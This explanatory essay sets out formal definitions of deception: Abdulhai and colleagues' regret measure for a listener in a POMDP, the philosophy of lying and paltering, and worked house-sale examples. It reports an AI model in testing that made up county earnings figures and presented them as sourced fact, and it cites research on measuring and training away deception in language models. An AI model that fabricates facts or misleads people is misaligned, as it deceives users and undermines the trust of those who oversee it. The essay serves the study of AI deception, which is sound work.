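# Defining deception formally for rational agents in partially observed Markov decision processes

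## Hidden states, beliefs and rational choice

Formal accounts of deception usually start with a speaker who knows something about the world and a listener who must act without knowing it. In a house sale, for example, the seller has lived in the house and knows whether the walls are damp. The buyer must decide whether to view it, and has little information except what the seller tells her. *Defining Deception in Decision Making* (Abdulhai, Caroll and colleagues, 2024) uses a pair like this to introduce a mathematical definition of deception based on how a speaker's action affects a listener's beliefs, choices and reward, not on whether a statement is false.

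The demand for a formal definition of deception comes mostly from researchers who study AI systems, and they want it mainly for measurement. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that language models behave deceptively in about 26% of dialogue turns, even under harmless-looking instructions. That figure depends on what the researchers counted. They scored the same conversations with five measures, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and the averages ranged from 0.17 to 0.51 for a set of dialogues in which a charity worker asks for donations. Some of the spread arises because the measures are different kinds of quantity, such as a share of sentences or a distance between beliefs. Even so, researchers have to decide what "deceptive" means before they can say how deceptive the charity worker was.

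A numerical definition of deception is also useful in training. Many AI systems learn by reinforcement, which means that a program tries out behaviour, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to increase that reward. To train such a program to stop deceiving people, engineers have to reduce the reward whenever it does so, and they need a rule for how much. Earlier machine-learning work offered little help with this, as Abdulhai and colleagues complained in 2024, because it mostly used human-labelled examples to train programs to spot deceptive statements.

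Deception is difficult to judge when nobody can read the agent's intentions. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a model in testing had failed to find some earnings figures for a California county, made them up and presented them as facts from a legitimate source, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*. It is hard to know what evidence would show whether the model meant to mislead anyone. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, so they cannot check whether a detector works. A definition in terms of beliefs and outcomes would give observers something to calculate, though it would not reveal what goes on inside the model.

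Ward, Toni and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty Is the Best Policy*, found several definitions of deception in game theory and symbolic AI but no overarching theory for learning agents in games. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) treated AI deception as a demonstrated risk, but still began by setting out a formal definition, drawn from the signalling theory that biologists apply to animals. Any definition that concerns the listener needs a way to represent what she believed and what those beliefs led her to do. Abdulhai and colleagues took theirs from a model much older than concerns about AI.

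### The parts of the model

A partially observed Markov decision process, or POMDP, models an agent that makes a sequence of choices and receives observations but does not see the true state of the world. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) borrowed the technique from operations research, and their paper, *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, is the standard account in AI. Their opening example is a robot in a large office building. The robot has a map, but it sometimes turns too far and sometimes mistakes a corridor for a corner, so it never knows for certain where it is.

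A POMDP has six parts, and the house sale has a simple version of each.

- *States* are the ways the world might be. For the buyer there are two: the house is sound, or it is damp.
- *Actions* are what the agent can do. The buyer can view the house or stay at home.
- *Transitions* give, for each state and action, the probability of each state that might come next. The robot's position changes when it moves. The house stays as it is whatever the buyer does.
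- *Rewards* give the value to the agent of taking each action in each state. Viewing a sound house is worth +10 to the buyer, viewing a damp one −5, and staying at home 0 in either case.
- *Observations* are the signals the agent may receive. The buyer hears the seller say "sound" or "damp".
- The *observation function* gives the probability of each observation in each state, after each action. The buyer thinks the seller truthful with probability 0.9, so she expects to hear "sound" with probability 0.9 if the house is sound and 0.1 if it is damp.

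An ordinary Markov decision process has only states, actions, transitions and rewards, and the agent always sees which state it is in. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action. Over many steps, the agent tries to maximise the expected sum of its rewards, often discounting later ones. The buyer decides only once, so discounting does not apply to her.

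A robot's observation function describes a sensor, which an engineer can test, but the buyer's describes a person. Abdulhai and colleagues write this function as the listener's model of the speaker's policy, where a policy is a rule that maps what an agent believes or knows to an action. They add that this model may not match the policy the speaker follows. Their 2025 paper uses a simple model in which the listener takes whatever the speaker states to be true with probability 1 − ε, for some small ε. The house buyer is a naive listener of this kind, with ε = 0.1. The state in that paper is a list of yes-or-no facts, and a message may mention some, all or none of them, but the buyer's calculation needs only one fact.

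### From an observation to a belief

The agent cannot see the state, so it keeps a belief, a probability distribution over the possible states. Kaelbling and colleagues considered a simpler method, in which the agent remembers only the most probable state, but rejected it because an agent has to take account of how unsure it is. A robot that is probably on the fourth floor but might well be on the seventh may do better to look for a landmark than to keep going. A full distribution, if computed correctly, also lets the agent forget its past actions and observations, because they hold no further information about the present state.

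The agent revises its belief by Bayes' rule. If the old belief is b, and the agent takes action a and then observes o, its new belief in a state s′ is

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, b)

The sum over s updates the old belief to account for the action's possible effects. The observation function O then gives more weight to the states in which o was likely. Dividing by Pr(o | a, b), the overall probability of the observation, makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

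Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with four squares in a row, where the third is the goal and the other three look identical. The agent is equally likely to start in any of those three. It tries to move east, which works with probability 0.9 and otherwise sends it west. If a wall is in the way, it stays put. After the move, it does not see the goal, so its belief becomes 0.10 for the first square, 0.45 for the second and 0.45 for the fourth. It could be in the first square only if the move failed, and not seeing the goal rules out the third.

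The house does not change, so the buyer's update is shorter. She starts with a belief of 0.3 that it is sound. When she hears "sound",

b′(sound) = (0.9 × 0.3) ÷ (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) = 0.27 ÷ 0.34 ≈ 0.79

The buyer believes that, of a hundred such houses, 30 are sound and 70 are damp. She expects the seller to say "sound" for 27 of the sound houses and seven of the damp ones. She would therefore hear "sound" 34 times, and the house would be sound in 27 of those cases.

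### From a belief to an action

The agent chooses the action with the highest expected reward. To calculate this for an action, it multiplies the reward in each state by its probability for that state and adds the results. If p is the buyer's probability for "sound", the expected reward is 10p − 5(1 − p) = 15p − 5 for viewing and 0 for staying at home. She therefore views only if p is greater than 1/3.

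| What the buyer has heard | Her belief in "sound" | Expected reward from viewing | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.30 | −0.5 | Stay at home |
| "Sound" | 0.79 | +6.9 | View |
| "Damp" | 0.05 | −4.3 | Stay at home |

Her prior belief is just below the threshold, and the seller's message raises it well above. With the same prior, she would have left the house even if she had trusted him much less, as long as she put the probability that he was truthful above about 0.54. But a message can also change a belief a lot without changing what the listener does. A more pessimistic buyer, with a prior of 0.05, would raise her belief to 0.32 on hearing "sound" and still stay at home.

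Agents in a POMDP can often give up some reward to get more information before they commit themselves. In another example from Kaelbling and colleagues, an agent faces two closed doors, one with a tiger behind it and the other with a reward. Opening the reward door gives +10, and opening the tiger door gives −100. Listening gives −1 and indicates the correct side 85% of the time. If the agent has no idea where the tiger is, opening a door has an expected reward of −45, so it listens. With a single decision left, it should open a door only if it is at least 90% sure where the tiger is. Hearing the tiger once makes it 85% sure, and hearing it twice on the same side makes it about 97% sure. The best long-run policy is to keep listening until the agent has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other.

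All of these calculations depend on the agent having a correct model of the world. Kaelbling and colleagues admit that their reward function on beliefs looks strange, since the agent seems to earn a reward just for believing that it is in a good state. They defend it by pointing out that the agent builds its belief from a correct model, so the reward it expects is the reward it will get on average. This defence fails if the model is wrong. Suppose the seller says "sound" about every house, damp or not. Then the word carries no information, the probability that the house is sound is still 0.3, and viewing it is worth −0.5 on average, but the buyer calculates +6.9. She has applied Bayes' rule correctly and chosen the best action given her beliefs, which is all that "rational" means in this setting, and her only mistake is what she assumed about the seller.

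Zhang and Zhu (2020), in *Deceptive Kernel Function on Observations of Discrete POMDP*, produced this kind of error on purpose. They left the agent's reasoning unchanged but added a function that tampers with observations before the agent receives them. In the harshest version, every observation the agent receives is false. In the tiger problem, an agent that still believes its hearing is 85% accurate would, after two such observations, be 97% sure that the tiger was behind the safe door, and would then open the door with the tiger behind it. In experiments on the tiger problem and on a simulated rover that inspects rocks, tampering could substantially lower the agent's rewards.

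### Regret

In decision theory, regret is the amount by which a choice falls short of a benchmark, usually the best action in hindsight. If the house is sound and the buyer stayed at home, her regret is 10; if it is damp and she went to view it, her regret is 5; otherwise it is zero. On her prior belief, she should stay at home, because the expected regret is 3 for staying and 3.5 for viewing. Maximising expected reward always gives the same answer as minimising expected regret, because what would have been best in hindsight does not depend on what she does. A more cautious rule, which Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, ignores the probabilities and minimises the worst possible regret. Under that rule she should view the house, because her worst regret would be 5 rather than 10. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (2024), a study of agents that reason about one another's reasoning, instead compares a victim's decision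 with that of a more sophisticated agent who could see through the bluff. The 2024 definition of deception uses yet another benchmark, and much of the argument over the definition is about whether that benchmark is the right one.

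## Lying, misleading and deceiving in ordinary and philosophical accounts

A seller who knows that his walls are damp and tells the buyer they are sound is lying. If he tells her only that he had them painted in the spring, which is true, she may well conclude that they are sound, and then he has misled her. He may have done so by accident, but if he mentioned the paint in order to give her the wrong idea, he has deceived her. A seller who lies may not deceive the buyer, because she may have read a surveyor's report and not believe him.

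Mahon's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, collects the philosophical arguments, including seventeen definitions of lying and seven of deceiving. In *Lying and Deception in Games* (2019), the economist Sobel sympathises with another author who thought an overwhelmed reader might wonder whether lying has any coherent meaning. But many of the definitions are variations on a traditional one, and the disputed conditions can be considered one at a time.

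The traditional definition of lying has four conditions: the speaker makes a statement, believes it to be false, makes it to another person, and intends that person to believe it. To deceive someone, as traditionally defined, is to intentionally cause them to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false.

A person can deceive without making a statement. Kant gives the example of someone who packs a bag as if for a holiday in order to catch a thief, and an unmarried woman can deceive people by wearing a wedding ring. The victim also need not be the person addressed. If two men believe the FBI is tapping their phone, and one tells the other that the pick-up is at midnight tomorrow, he may deceive the agents, but on the traditional definition he has not lied to them.

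### Falsity and belief

The Oxford English Dictionary defines a lie as a false statement made with the intention to deceive. Philosophers who doubt that the statement has to be false often cite Sartre's story *The Wall*, in which guards ask a prisoner, Pablo Ibbieta, where his comrade Gris is hiding. Ibbieta believes that Gris is with his cousins, so he says that Gris is in the cemetery. Gris is in fact in the cemetery, and the guards arrest him there. On the traditional philosophical definition, which requires the speaker to believe the statement is false, Ibbieta lied even though what he said was true. He would have said the same thing if Gris had stayed with his cousins, so it seems odd that a coincidence could determine whether he lied.

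The best reason to require that a lie be false is practical, since a court can often check a statement against the facts but can't look up what the speaker believed. Sobel, who defines lies by the speaker's beliefs, concedes that anyone enforcing a law against lying would want an objective standard of truth. The philosopher Thomas Carson includes falsity in his definitions of lying but is willing to drop it. Falsity alone is not enough. Someone who falsely says that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction, but believes it, is mistaken and not lying. Deceiving requires the listener's belief to be false, whatever the speaker said. Ibbieta therefore did not deceive the guards about where Gris was, because what they came to believe was true.

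Carson thinks it is too strict to require that a liar believe his statement to be false. On his view, it is enough that the liar does not believe it to be true. He loosens the definition of deceiving in the same way, and an example from Bas van Fraassen shows why. Michael has no idea whether a bridge is safe, but he convinces Gertrude that it is, and it happens to be dangerous. Carson would say that Michael has deceived her about the bridge. A defender of the stricter condition could reply that Michael deceived her only about how much he knew, because that was the only false belief he knew he was giving her. The AI model that made up earnings figures for a California county may also have had no idea whether what it said was true, if it makes sense to say that it believed anything.

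Others would drop the condition. Sissela Bok defines a lie as any stated message that is intentionally deceptive, so a true statement can be a lie. This has some appeal, since the speaker's purpose and the listener's mistake can be the same whether the statement is true or false. It also fits a joke in which Trofim, on a train from Moscow, asks Pavel where he is going, and Pavel says to Pinsk. Trofim calls him a liar, because he knows that Pavel really is going to Pinsk and said so only to make him think he was going to Minsk. Traditionalists would say that Pavel was trying to deceive Trofim without lying to him. They distinguish what the speaker vouched for from what he hoped the listener would infer, and without that distinction we would have no separate word for deceiving someone through what we vouch for.

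### Intention

Many recent philosophers deny that a liar must intend to deceive anyone. In one of Carson's examples, a student tells a dean that he did not cheat on an exam, knowing that the dean punishes only those who confess. The student does not expect the dean to believe him, and may even enjoy the thought that the dean knows he is guilty. Carson still calls this a lie, because the student has guaranteed the truth of something he knows to be false.

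Don Fallis agrees that lying does not require an intent to deceive, and defines it as asserting what one believes to be false. In his 2009 account, a speaker asserts something if he states it while believing that a particular norm of conversation is in force, the rule against saying what one believes to be false. This definition wrongly counts Mark Antony as a liar when he tells the Romans, in Shakespeare's play, that Brutus is an honourable man. Antony does not believe this, and the rule is in force, but he breaks it openly so that the crowd will understand the opposite. To exclude such cases, Fallis changed the definition in 2012 so that a liar must intend to communicate something false.

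Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan defend the older view that a lie is a breach of faith. In their account, a speaker lies only if he thinks the circumstances entitle the listener to take him at his word. A man who tells a thief holding him by the throat that he has no money has not lied, because the thief had no right to expect the truth. Carson objects that a notorious liar could then never lie to people who he knows distrust him. As Mahon points out, Carson's own definition seems to have the same result. It is hard to see how a student who denies cheating can guarantee anything to a dean who already knows that he cheated, and Carson himself accepts that two hardened negotiators who expect each other to misstate their limits are not lying. *Lying and Deception* considers a weaker defence of the traditional definition, that it may still capture the type of lie that mainly interests philosophers.

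Accounts disagree about whether deceiving must be intentional. Suppose Steffi correctly tells Paul that there is a talk on Lewis and the Christians on Friday. She means the philosopher David Lewis, but Paul thinks she means C. S. Lewis. Chisholm and Feehan allow unintentional deception, so they can say that she deceived him. Carson and many others would say that she only misled him. If intention did not matter, they argue, a white object that looks red in a certain light would be deceiving people, and so would anyone who passed on an honest mistake. The opposing argument is that Paul is equally wrong about the talk whatever Steffi meant, and someone who wants to protect listeners has reason to care about that. The 2024 definition does not require intention, though some rival formal definitions do.

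### What has to happen to the listener

A statement can be a lie even if nobody believes it, as when a girl falsely says that she got no homework today and her listener sees through it. Seana Shiffrin finds it very odd to suppose that whether someone has lied could depend on how credulous the listener is. "Deceive", however, is what philosophers call a success verb, so a speaker has deceived a listener only if the listener falls for it. Some psychologists prefer to define dishonesty by the attempt, which makes sense if the aim is to judge the speaker's character, because a failed attempt reveals as much about it as a successful one. But a failed attempt leaves the listener's beliefs unchanged, so an account of what deception does to listeners must distinguish failed attempts from successful ones.

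Philosophers argue more about which results count as successful deception. Chisholm and Feehan recognise four changes or failures of belief, each of which the speaker may cause or allow. Most of the examples here come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

| Effect on the listener | The speaker brings it about | The speaker lets it happen |
|---|---|---|
| She gains a false belief | He tells her something false and she believes him | He lets her believe a report that his chief executive resigned for health reasons, when he knows the firm forced the man out |
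| She keeps a false belief | He says something that stops her giving it up | He does not correct a child who believes in Santa Claus |
| She loses a true belief | He distracts her so that she forgets it | He does not stop a distraction that makes her forget it |
| She never gains a true belief | He hides the page of the newspaper that reports a distant earthquake | He does not mention the earthquake |

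Many philosophers accept the second row as well as the first, because sustaining a false belief is much like creating one. The last two rows are more doubtful. Mahon objects that ignorance is different from error. Someone who does not know the capital of Estonia is ignorant, but someone who thinks it is Riga is mistaken, and only the second could be a victim of deception. Chisholm and Feehan can answer that the speaker has worked against the truth whether the result is ignorance or error, though they admit that Augustine and Aquinas did not use the word "deception" for hiding the truth.

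In a POMDP, beliefs are probabilities, so the distinction between removing a true belief and creating a false one becomes a matter of degree. Suppose a house is damp and the buyer gives that a probability of 0.7. If the seller lowers her probability to 0.5, she is undecided. If he lowers it to 0.21, she is fairly confident that the house is not damp, which is false. The philosophical definitions treat these as different kinds of result, but in the model they differ only in how far the seller has lowered the same probability.

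Philosophers also disagree about how a deceiver must cause the belief. If Andrew operates on Ben's brain and Ben wakes up believing that there are vampires in England, it seems wrong to say that Andrew deceived him. If Andrew instead convinces Ben by writing a book that purports to prove it, he has deceived him. Several philosophers therefore require the deceiver to produce evidence for the belief. A speaker in the 2024 model always does something like this, since he affects the listener's belief by sending a message that she observes.

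The traditional definition of lying excludes omission, because someone who stays silent has made no statement. The exception is a silence that both sides understand as an answer. A Californian court found a prospective juror, Eric Meza, guilty of perjury because he had not raised his hand in response to questions, which the court took as a "no". The claim that people can deceive by omission is easier to defend. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2014) describes an earlier experiment by Schweitzer and Croson in which people negotiated the sale of a computer with a faulty hard drive. Buyers who did not ask a direct question never heard about the fault. A seller in that position can profit from the buyer's mistake without making a false statement.

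Everyone leaves out most of what they know. Chisholm and Feehan's broadest definition covers omissions and does not require intent, so it seems to count people as deceivers if they fail to mention a distant earthquake to someone who has not heard about it. To avoid this, a definition needs to specify what the speaker ought to have said or how the omission harmed the listener.

### How ordinary speakers use "lie"

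In 1981 the linguists Coleman and Kay tested which of these conditions matter to ordinary speakers. They suspected that "lie" has no strict definition and that people instead judge how closely a statement resembles a prototype, or typical lie. In their prototype, the statement is false, the speaker believes it is false, and the speaker intends to deceive. They wrote eight stories, one for each combination of these three elements being present or absent. According to Sobel's summary, people judged whether the statement in each story was a lie and said how confident they were that others would agree.

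If the theory was right, adding an element to a story should make it seem more of a lie. In nineteen pairs of the eight stories, one story has all the elements of the other and at least one more. Coleman and Kay reported that most people gave the higher score to the predicted story in all nineteen pairs, and that eighteen of these results were significant at the 0.01 level (quoted in the linguistics blog hellog's *「嘘」のプロトタイプ意味論*, 2016). To weigh the elements against each other, they then compared stories that differed in exactly two. The speaker's belief that his statement was false mattered most, followed by the intention to deceive and then actual falsity.

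The four stories people most often classified as lies were the four in which the speaker believed his statement to be false. A story with only that element ranked above one in which the statement was false and the speaker meant to deceive, but believed what he said. Sobel takes the finding as some support for his own formal definition of a lie, which depends on what the words mean and what the speaker believes, not on how the listener will react. Studies of Spanish, Arabic and Hungarian speakers also found belief to be the most important element, although some later experiments found actual falsity to be more central.

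Coleman and Kay asked about lying, and their ranking can't be carried over to deceiving, as one of their own examples shows. John asks Mary whether she has seen Valentino, her former boyfriend, this week. She replies that Valentino has been ill with mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she had a date with him the night before. Mary is plainly trying to deceive John, although she has said nothing she believes to be false.

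### Paltering

Mary's reply is an example of paltering, the active use of true statements to create a false impression. Bill Clinton gave a well-known example in a January 1998 interview about his relationship with Monica Lewinsky, a former intern, when he said that there "is not" a sexual relationship. The relationship had ended months before, so the present tense made his statement true, but many viewers took it to cover the past as well.

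Rogers and colleagues distinguish paltering from a false statement, because the words are true, and from an omission, because the speaker uses those words to mislead. In their example, a recruiter has interviewed several people and found that only one, Claire, could do the job. He could lie to her by saying that he has five qualified candidates, or omit the truth by changing the subject when she asks about the others. He could also palter by telling her that the position is in great demand and that he received more than 100 résumés, many from qualified people. Claire will probably conclude that he could easily hire someone else, and will ask for less money.

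In a pilot survey of 65 executives on a negotiation course, about two-thirds said that they paltered, or misled others with true statements, in some or most of their negotiations, and 80% thought of it as honest. In a later experiment, people who had been misled this way judged paltering to be as unethical as making a false statement, while outside observers were more lenient. The palterer can defend each of his sentences, but the listener judges him by what she ended up believing. Anyone who tests a definition of deception against human opinion should therefore expect the answer to depend partly on whether they ask the speaker, the listener or an observer.

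### Four reasons against a falsehood test

Machine-learning researchers had mostly defined deception as making false statements, and in 2024 Abdulhai and colleagues gave four reasons why this definition is inadequate. The first is that omissions can be unavoidable. A house has more features than a seller could describe in one conversation, so he has to leave some out. A definition must therefore distinguish harmless omissions from harmful ones, which counting false statements can't do because neither kind contains any.

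The second reason is that it is also zero for a palterer, who misleads with statements that are technically true. Neither point is new to philosophers, since even the traditional definition of deceiving doesn't require the speaker to say anything false. But the habit persists in AI research. In 2025, Abdulhai and colleagues criticized existing measures for mostly assessing the form of a statement, such as whether it was false or seemed misleading, instead of its effect on the listener.

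The third reason is that a false statement can leave the listener with a more accurate belief, depending on what she believed before. Suppose a house has one damp patch, and a suspicious buyer assumes that every wall is soaked. The seller tells her the house is perfectly dry. She does not quite believe him, but she decides the damp cannot be as bad as she thought, which brings her closer to the truth. Fallis describes a speaker who does this deliberately. He knows the listener distrusts him, so he says something false so that she will believe something true. This is not a lie on the traditional definition, because he does not intend her to believe his statement.

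Finally, a false statement can lead the listener to a choice that serves her own goals better. Suppose the damp patch would be cheap to repair and the house would suit the buyer well, but she refuses to view any house with damp. The seller says there is none, she believes him, and she goes to see the house. She makes a better choice because of a false belief about the walls. Philosophers have more to object to in this case, because by the traditional definitions the seller has both lied to her and deceived her.

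Hugo Grotius, the seventeenth-century jurist, held that someone who comforts a sick friend with a falsehood has not lied, because the friend benefits and would presumably consent. Mahon reports the objection that such definitions are morally lax, since they excuse deceptive statements that would otherwise deserve criticism. A definition based only on how well the listener's choice turned out is open to the same objection. A buyer might be glad to have seen a house, for example, and still feel, with some justice, that the seller had deceived her about its walls.

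## Deception as a loss to the listener: the regret definition

Abdulhai and colleagues (2024) define a speaker as deceptive if the listener would have done better not to interact with him. The degree of deception is the size of the listener's loss. For example, a buyer who views a damp house because the seller called it sound ends up worse off than if the two had never spoken. Abdulhai and colleagues concede that equating deception with a bad result for the listener may seem strange, but they argue that a result can include anything she cares about, so with a careful choice of what to count, one formula can cover even white lies and true but misleading statements.

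In their example, a buyer, Luca, must decide whether to sign up for a house viewing. The seller, Sam, sees the true state of the house and sends a message about some of its features, such as the number of bedrooms. Luca interprets the message using a prior belief about the house and a possibly mistaken assumption about how honest Sam is, then takes the action with the highest expected reward. The sale of the damp house has the same structure, and the buyer's prior, trust and rewards are unchanged.

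### The speaker's decision problem

Abdulhai and colleagues model the speaker's side of the exchange as what they call a communication POMDP, in which the speaker is the one who cannot see the whole state. The seller knows everything about his walls, but he doesn't know what the buyer believes or how much she trusts him.

| Part of the model | What it contains | In the house sale |
|---|---|---|
| States | Every combination of a state of the world, a belief the listener might hold about it, and a policy she might assume the speaker follows | The house is damp, the buyer's probability for "sound" is 0.3, and she assumes the seller is truthful with probability 0.9 |
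| Actions | The messages the speaker can send | "Sound" or "damp" |
| Transitions | The probability of each next state after a message, given the policy the listener assumes | After "sound", the house is still damp and her trust is still 0.9, but her probability for "sound" is now 0.79 |
| Rewards | The value to the speaker of the change his message brings about, which depends on the listener's response | For example, 1 if she views the house and 0 if she does not |
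| Observations | The listener's actions | She books a viewing or stays at home |
| Observation function | The action the speaker will see in each state, which her belief and her policy settle with certainty | At a belief of 0.79 she always books |

In a Markov model, the present state and action must be enough to predict what happens next, so the state has to include more than the condition of the house. Suppose the seller says "sound" about the same house to three buyers. The original buyer believes him and books. Another has the same prior but thinks he is as likely to lie as not, so she learns nothing from the message and stays at home. The pessimist with a prior of 0.05 trusts him as much as the original buyer does, but she stays at home too. The state must therefore include both the buyer's belief and the policy she attributes to the seller.

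The speaker's reward depends on the listener's beliefs for the same reason. A seller who earns 1 for each viewing gets nothing from the word "sound" unless it moves the buyer's belief past 1/3. According to Gmytrasiewicz's *How to Do Things with Words*, the value of any message comes from the beliefs it produces, and an agent can plan what to say just as it plans any other action.

Since the speaker cannot observe the listener's belief, he has to infer it from what she does. If the seller knows that the buyer's prior is 0.3 but is unsure whether she trusts him at 0.9 or at 0.5, he can say "sound" and see whether she books. If she stays at home, he learns that her trust is 0.5. If he knows neither her prior nor her trust, he can infer from a booking only that her belief is now above 1/3.

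Working all this out can be hard, so Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that a speaker might assume a simple model of the listener. They consider a naive listener a reasonable assumption because people generally do not think anyone is deceiving them. In the 2025 paper, they gave the speaker direct access to a naive listener's policy. The house in that paper has five features, such as a garage and a quiet neighbourhood. The seller can tell the truth about each feature, lie about it or leave it out, which gives him 3⁵ = 243 possible messages at every turn.

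The communication POMDP describes the choice a speaker faces, but it does not define deception. The speaker's reward may give him a reason to mislead. A seller who earns 1 per viewing, for example, would call this house sound whatever its condition. Judging whether he has deceived the buyer requires a separate calculation that uses her reward, not his.

### The formula and its sign

Abdulhai and colleagues measure deception by comparing the listener's reward after the interaction with the reward she would have received by acting on her prior belief. In slightly simplified notation, the formula they printed in 2024 is

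Regret(s, π_L, π_S) = Σₜ E[r_L(s, aₜ) | aₜ ~ π_L(bₜ)] − Σₜ E[r_L(s, aₜ) | aₜ ~ π_L(b₀)]

The first sum is the listener's reward when she acts on the beliefs she forms during the interaction, and the second is her reward when she acts on her prior throughout. If a message lowers the buyer's reward by 5, the formula gives −5. But the paper defines the speaker as deceptive when regret is positive, altruistic when it is negative and neutral when it is zero. These definitions contradict the formula, which gives deceptive speakers a negative score.

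The verdicts are almost certainly what they intended, since they describe deception as a reduction in the listener's reward. Regret is also normally a shortfall. Battigalli (2026), for instance, models regret in games as the gap between what a player gets and what he believes he would have got by choosing differently. The repair is to subtract in the other order:

**Deceptive regret = Σₜ E[r_L(s, aₜ) | aₜ ~ π_L(b₀)] − Σₜ E[r_L(s, aₜ) | aₜ ~ π_L(bₜ)]**

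The sign would matter a great deal to an engineer using the formula in training. Subtracting regret from a program's reward is meant to discourage deception, but with the printed version the program would gain 5 for sending the buyer to a damp house and lose 10 for sending her to a sound one. The printed order makes sense only for a quantity that someone wants to increase, such as the listener's gain from the conversation.

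### Reading the formula

In both sums, s is the true state. The buyer acts on her beliefs, but her payoff depends on the actual condition of the house. After hearing "sound" she expects +6.9 from a viewing, but in a damp house she gets −5, which is 11.9 less than she expected. *ℵ-IPOMDP* describes this kind of gap, between the value a victim expects from an action and the value she receives, as the value of a deceptive policy. Deceptive regret is only 5, because it compares the −5 with the 0 she would have received without the message.

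Both sums also use the same policy for the listener, π_L, so they differ only in her belief. If a message changes her belief but not her action, and she cares only about the action's result, her regret is zero.

The expectation E averages over any randomness in the speaker's messages and the listener's choices, so the formula scores the speaker's policy, π_S. A single message is treated as the policy of always sending it. If the seller calls damp houses sound half the time and admits the damp otherwise, his deceptive regret for a damp house is 2.5.

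The sums cover the whole interaction. Suppose an investor decides each month whether to pay into a fund, and will see no results until the end of the year. She has the same prior, trust and rewards as the house buyer, and the fund is a bad one. In month 0 she has heard nothing and stays out. In month 1 her adviser tells her that the fund is sound, so she pays in and loses 5. In month 2 he admits that it is bad. For a naive listener the two messages cancel exactly, so her belief returns to 0.3 and she stays out. If she had acted on her prior every month, she would have lost nothing, so her deceptive regret is 5. If he had corrected himself before she paid in, her regret would have been zero.

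A naive listener also treats repetition as new evidence. In the 2025 paper, she updates her belief on each message as it arrives. If the adviser had said "sound" twice instead of correcting himself, her belief would have risen to 0.97, and she would have lost another 5.

The formula can give a positive result even if the investor feels no regret. In Battigalli's account, regret depends on what a player believes after the event, because he compares his payoff with what he then thinks he could have had. Someone who knows the true state and can estimate the listener's beliefs can calculate deceptive regret, and the result is the same even if the listener never discovers the truth. This is useful for monitoring a program that talks to many people, most of whom may never find out that it misled them.

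### The damp house

The buyer would stay at home and get 0 if she acted on her prior belief. After the seller says "sound", she views the house and gets −5 because it is damp. Her deceptive regret is 0 − (−5) = 5, so the seller is deceptive. The seller's statement also lowers her probability that the house is damp from 0.70 to about 0.21.

If the house is sound, the same message leads her to view it and gain 10, when she would otherwise have stayed at home for 0. Her deceptive regret is then −10, so the seller counts as altruistic, even if he only wanted his commission. In this definition, "altruistic" and "deceptive" describe only whether she gained or lost from the interaction.

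A seller who calls every house sound without looking is therefore deceptive about some houses and altruistic about others. The formula applies to one state at a time, and Abdulhai and colleagues do not specify how to average over states. If 30% of houses are sound, as the buyer believes, his average deceptive regret is 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 10 = 0.5, which makes him slightly deceptive. An honest seller would score −3. But if 40% of houses were sound and the buyer still believed 30% were, the seller who never looks would score −1 and count as altruistic overall. His messages would still contain no information, but they would happen to correct her pessimism. This is one reason to question whether her prior belief is the right comparison point.

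### Choosing the listener's reward

Anyone applying the definition must choose the listener's reward, r_L. One natural choice is the task reward, which for the buyer is the value of viewing the house or staying at home. This choice gives task regret, which is what we have calculated so far.

Task regret depends heavily on what the listener wants. Suppose the buyer is a builder who wants damp houses to renovate, so viewing a damp house is worth +10 to her and viewing a sound one −5. On her prior, damp is likely, so she would view the house. After the seller says "sound", she expects to lose about 1.9 by going, so she stays at home. The house is damp, so she misses the 10 she would have gained by viewing it. A neighbour who enjoys looking round any house would view it whatever the seller said, so her task regret would be zero. The seller tells all three women the same falsehood, and it changes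 their beliefs by the same amount.

The neighbour now has a false belief about the house, which many people would consider enough for deception. To capture this, Abdulhai and colleagues propose belief regret, which uses the accuracy of the listener's beliefs as an alternative reward. A simple version subtracts the probability she gives to the truth after the interaction from the probability she gave it before. The table applies this version and task regret to the original buyer.

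| True state | The seller says | Her choice, before and after | Task regret | Her probability for the truth | Belief regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damp | "Sound" | Stay, then view | +5 | 0.70 to 0.21 | +0.49 |
| Damp | "Damp" | Stay, then stay | 0 | 0.70 to 0.95 | −0.25 |
| Sound | "Sound" | Stay, then view | −10 | 0.30 to 0.79 | −0.49 |
| Sound | "Damp" | Stay, then stay | 0 | 0.30 to 0.05 | +0.25 |

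In the last row, the seller falsely tells the buyer that a sound house is damp. Her belief in the truth falls almost to zero, but she would not have viewed the house anyway, so he is neutral by task regret and deceptive by belief regret. In the second row, an honest warning has the same task regret but is altruistic by belief regret.

This version of belief regret is one of several that would fit the 2024 description, because the paper does not specify how to measure the accuracy of beliefs or give separate formulas for task regret and belief regret. It gives only the general formula and the verdicts, with task reward and the accuracy of beliefs as example choices for r_L. The paper is a three-page extended abstract, and Abdulhai's personal website lists no other version.

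The general formula also has a small technical gap, because it rewards the listener for an action in a state, and a belief is not an action. One way to close the gap is to imagine that she also announces her probabilities and earns a reward for their accuracy. The measure of accuracy then affects what she should announce. Suppose she thinks the house is damp with probability 0.7, and her reward is the probability she announces for whatever turns out to be true. Her expected reward is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 if she reports her belief honestly, but 0.7 if she exaggerates and claims to be certain of damp. If the reward is instead the logarithm of the probability she announces for the truth, she does best to report exactly what she believes.

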